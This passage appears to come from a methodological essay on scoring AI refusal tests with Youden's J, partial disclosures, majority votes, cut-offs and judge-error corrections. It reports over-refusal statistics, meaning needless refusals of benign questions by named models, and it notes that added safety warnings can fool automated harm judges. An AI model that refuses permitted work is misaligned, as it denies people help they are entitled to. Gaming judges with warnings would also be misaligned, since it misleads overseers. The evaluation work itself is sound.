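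- 31% if partial disclosures count as answers
- 54% if the tester drops them
- 74% if they count as refusals

The right figure depends on what information the replies contained. The category includes both general concepts and usable steps, and the rates don't separate them.

Partial disclosures also occur with benign molecules, where Fable 5 at low effort had a refusal rate of 26% and a partial-disclosure rate of 32%. Its false positive rate is 18%, 26% or 50% under the same three rules. A chemist who receives only half of a harmless synthesis would probably call that a refusal, while a safety officer might call half of a nerve agent synthesis an answer. The strictest rule therefore counts partial disclosures as errors in both classes.

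The next table gives approximate values of J under each rule, calculated from rounded averages over the four notations.

| Treatment of partial disclosures | GPT-5.5, low effort | GPT-5.5, high effort | Fable 5, low effort | Fable 5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Answers in both classes | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Refusals in both classes | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
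| Errors in both classes | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Dropping partial disclosures gives the highest J in every column. Under that rule, Fable 5's J falls with more reasoning. It rises with more reasoning if partial disclosures count as refusals or errors, because Fable 5's partial-disclosure rate on benign molecules fell from 32% to 5%. GPT-5.5 is level with or ahead of Fable 5 under every rule, but its lead at high effort varies from 0.09 to 0.23.

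Excluding some replies can be reasonable, but a paper should report how many it excluded from each class so that readers can recalculate J under a different rule.

### Several replies to one question

Testers who ask each question several times can score every reply separately or give each question a single result. Weidener and colleagues calculate refusal rates and J from individual replies, but use a majority vote over five replies to count how many prompts got a different result between versions of Claude Opus.

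The choice can have a large effect. Suppose a model refuses each hazardous question 60% of the time and each benign question 20% of the time, and its replies are independent.

| A question counts as refused if | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reply is a refusal | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| At least one of five is | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| At least two of five are | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
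| At least three of five are | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| At least four of five are | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| All five are | 0.08 | Below 0.01 | 0.08 |

A majority vote raises J from 0.40 to 0.62 without any change in the model. The higher figure would suit a service that generated five replies and followed the majority. Most users see one reply, so the first row describes their experience better.

The last row applies to anyone who can keep asking and needs only one answer, whether a poisoner or a chemist with a legitimate question. Needless refusals almost disappear, but the model withholds an answer to only 8% of hazardous questions. For a severe hazard, a sensitivity based on single replies may make the model look much safer than it is.

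If a model always responds to a question in the same way, every row gives the same result, so the vote matters most for models whose replies vary.

### Choosing a cut-off on a score

In the earlier example of an invented filter, a cut-off of 50 gave the highest J of the five tested, at 0.78. On a smooth ROC curve, J is highest where the slope is 1, which means that a slightly lower cut-off would block the same extra percentage of hazardous and benign questions. If the provider lowered the cut-off further, the share of benign questions blocked would grow faster than the share of hazardous ones. The cut-off with the highest J is the best choice only if sensitivity and specificity deserve equal weight.

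Older work on chemical toxicity shows how much the cut-off can matter. Myklebust, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Adverse Biological Effects of Chemicals Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, trained models to predict whether a chemical would kill a given species at a given concentration. About 84% of the cases were lethal. By default, a model predicted death if its score was above 0.5. In the easiest of four tests, one simple model had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.66 at this default, for a J of 0.60. Raising the cut-off to about 0.81 increased J to 0.67. Another model classified nearly every case as lethal at the default cut-off, and a higher cut-off raised its J from 0.02 to 0.20.

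The cut-off also changed which of the simpler models listed had the highest J. The top model at the default cut-off scored 0.734. When each model used its own best cut-off, that model scored 0.743, behind another at 0.765.

A maximised J is too high on average if the tester chooses the cut-off and calculates J on the same questions, because the best cut-off partly reflects chance. Consider a filter whose scores have nothing to do with hazard. Its true J is zero at every cut-off, but the highest J in a sample with *n* questions per class and no tied scores is on average:

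Average highest J = [4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1] / 2n

Here C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2n. The result is about 0.08 with 100 questions per class, 0.12 with 50 and 0.17 with 20. A small test could therefore make a worthless filter look slightly useful. Choosing the cut-off on one set of questions and reporting J on another avoids this problem. Myklebust and colleagues likewise recommend using separate validation data to choose a cut-off for practical use.

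A provider can instead fix the false positive rate in advance and compare filters by their sensitivity at that rate. With a limit of 1%, a service would block about 1,000 of every 100,000 benign questions. To meet that limit, the invented filter would need a cut-off of 75, which lowers its sensitivity from 85% to 40% and its J from 0.78 to 0.39.

This method needs only benign questions to set the cut-off, so the provider can keep all its hazardous questions for measuring sensitivity. Very low limits on the false positive rate require many benign questions. Even if the filter blocks none of them, it takes about 3,840 questions to bring the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval below 0.1%. For chemical weapons, a provider might prefer to fix a minimum sensitivity and accept whatever false positive rate follows.

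Developers who publish the recall and false positive rate of a safety filter should also publish the cut-off and explain how they chose it. Otherwise a filter with 95% recall may look better than one with 85% only because its developer set a lower cut-off.

### What counts as a good J

Weidener and colleagues describe a J above 0.6 as high discrimination and a J below 0.2 as poor, but cite no source for either threshold. The formula for J gives neither threshold a special meaning. Myklebust and colleagues consider any toxicity test useful if its J is above zero.

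Whether a given J is good enough depends on the prevalence of hazardous questions and the harm from each kind of error. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 questions are hazardous and that a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. A model that refuses 16 of the hazardous questions and no benign ones has a J of only 0.16. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, its errors do 8,400 units, slightly less than the 8,493 for the example model, whose J is 0.78. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, a model with a sensitivity of 0.66 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a J of 0.61, but its errors do more than three times as much harm as refusing every question would.

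The labels also don't show sampling error. Claude Opus 4.6 has a J of 0.667, which counts as high. If all its replies are independent, the simple 95% interval is about 0.61 to 0.73. If its five replies to each prompt always agree, the interval widens to about 0.53 to 0.80, and the model might not belong in the high group. The label can also change with the choice of hazardous class. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would be "poor" if that class were the dual-use prompts and "high" if it were the openly harmful controls.

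Weidener and colleagues also say that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the controls. With 75 replies per model, this means at least 72 refusals. Gemini had exactly 72. Nemotron 3 Super had 67, but it is still in the top group in two later tables because its J is close to that of the other models there.

A minimum sensitivity for openly harmful requests makes sense, but 15 prompts are too few to show that a model meets this one. A model would have to refuse all of 73 different prompts to bring the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval up to 95%.

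The classification of models also depends on a cutoff for partial answers. Weidener and colleagues classify nine of 18 leading models as hedging but still helping, because they refuse fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially answer at least 10%. If the minimum were 20%, only four models would qualify. They report a statistically significant difference in partial-answer rates between these nine models and the two that refuse few prompts and rarely hedge. However, they used the same rates to form the groups, so the groups were bound to differ.

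### How well judges agree

Weidener and colleagues compared the keyword rule that scored their controls with the panel of three language models that judged replies to the other prompts. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of a sample of 150 replies from the main test, but many of these were easy cases in which a model plainly answered. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the rule missed. The published kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.941, which is consistent with about 54 refusals in the sample. The rule would then have found 50 of them, or 93%.

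The rule applies only to the first 600 characters of a reply and counts an empty reply as a refusal, whereas the J values from the main test exclude non-responsive replies. A J value calculated with the controls as the hazardous class therefore combines two definitions of refusal.

The panel records the label that most judges chose, or the most restrictive label if all three differ. All three differed on 257 of 12,684 replies, and 256 of these were recorded as refusals or non-responsive replies. The tie rule would produce this pattern even if the judges disagreed about whether the model had answered, so the pattern doesn't support Weidener and colleagues' conclusion that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. Only two of the five labels describe answers, so three different labels must include at least one more restrictive label, and the rule selects the most restrictive. For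 example, a reply labelled compliance, partial compliance and direct refusal would count as a direct refusal. The effect is limited because only 143 of the disputed replies were to dual-use prompts, about 3% of all replies to those prompts.

In the follow-up test of system prompts, the judge that mislabelled long replies distorted the results more. It labelled 58.1% of the replies non-responsive, while the other two judges used that label for 17.3% and 10.5%. With non-responsive replies counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1 refused 93.3% of prompts with no system prompt and 77.2% with an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Without them, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%. The instruction therefore appears to reduce refusals under the first definition and roughly double them under the second, which Weidener and colleagues used.

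Human experts disagree too, especially when asked a vague question. Li and colleagues asked three doctoral students with relevant expertise to assess material from 173 high-risk science questions. Each sample took an average of 1.47 hours. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.568 on a single harm score from 1 to 5, but 0.811 on executability and 0.768 on how much a reply added to public knowledge.

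Agreement on a composite of these ratings reached 0.832. But the composite's formula multiplies the ratings by the question's severity level, which was the same for all three experts, so some of that agreement is automatic. The figures for the individual ratings are better evidence that experts agree more when they answer a specific question. A judge classifying partial answers should probably decide whether the reply contains a workable procedure, instead of whether it seems harmful overall.

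Language models also did better with a more specific task. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated executability directly, its agreement with the experts was 0.548, measured by weighted kappa. With the checklist and a search for evidence, agreement rose to 0.764.

Li and colleagues then tested how easily small changes to a reply could mislead automated judges. Adding safety warnings without changing the harmful content cut the average harm score from StrongReject, an existing scoring method, by 54%. Changing critical values so that a procedure would no longer work had almost no effect on the scores of judges that rated the reply as a whole. Such judges could miss a dangerous answer because it includes warnings, or rate a useless answer as dangerous.

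### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge that is equally accurate on hazardous and benign questions multiplies the true J by its own J, which is a good reason to choose judges by J or by balanced accuracy, as Collot and colleagues recommend. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, a tester can also correct each refusal rate. Here sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of answers that it recognises as answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and solves the earlier equation for a measured refusal rate to find the true one:

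True rate = (measured rate + judge's specificity − 1) / judge's J

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. On 164 pairs labelled by humans, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (specificity 0.968), which gives a J of 0.84.

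Suppose a refusal judge had the same accuracy. For the example model, whose true refusal rates are 85% and 7%, the judge would report about 75% and 9%, for a J of 0.65. Dividing by 0.84 recovers the true value of 0.78. The correction also adds uncertainty, because the 0.84 comes from a small sample and has a 95% margin of about ±0.09. That uncertainty alone would make any true J from about 0.71 to 0.87 plausible, however many questions the test contained.

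The correction works poorly in three situations:

- **The judge is barely better than chance.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the judge's J is small, because the formula divides by it.
- **Too few human labels are available.** In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity on one set of films depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.
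- **The judge finds no positive cases.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of automated transactions in which a judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula then gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

A more common problem in refusal tests may be that the judge is less accurate on one class of question than the other. Suppose a model answers every question but adds warnings to its hazardous answers. If the judge mistakes 20% of those answers and 2% of the benign ones for refusals, the measured J is 0.18 when the true J is zero. Dividing by the judge's average J cannot bring this to zero. The tester needs human labels in both classes to correct each refusal rate for the judge's accuracy on that class.

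A judge's accuracy can also vary between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the correction can in principle reuse one set of human labels for several models, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. The faulty judge in RefusalBench did not meet this condition, because it failed most often on long replies from certain models.

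An alternative known as PPI++ avoids this assumption by using human labels for each tested model:

Estimated rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample)

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people label 30% of a sample of replies to hazardous questions as refusals, while the judge labels 26% of that sample and 28% of the whole set as refusals. With λ = 1, the estimated refusal rate is 30% + (28% − 26%), or 32%. The method needs new labels for every model, which is expensive but safer when models refuse in different styles.

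People who label replies to check a judge should not see its verdict, which is easy to hide. Reviewers in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* could see the verdict while they worked, which may have biased their labels towards it. The labels should also use the same unit as the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* had a sensitivity for patterns of defects but needed one for single turns in a conversation, so its corrected figures are only rough. A refusal test would make the same mistake if it measured a judge's accuracy on majority votes and used that figure to correct rates for single replies.

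The interval for a corrected rate should include uncertainty about the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by repeatedly resampling the papers and drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. A refusal test could resample prompts in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the interval and a way to allocate human labels that shortens it.

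Low over-refusal rates are especially hard to correct. A judge with a specificity of 0.968 would mark about 3% of replies to benign questions as refusals even if the model had refused none, so a true rate of 0.1% would be almost impossible to distinguish from zero. In such cases, people can read every reply the judge marks as a refusal, only about 32 in 1,000, and remove the false alarms. They can then read a random sample of the remaining replies to estimate how many refusals the judge missed.
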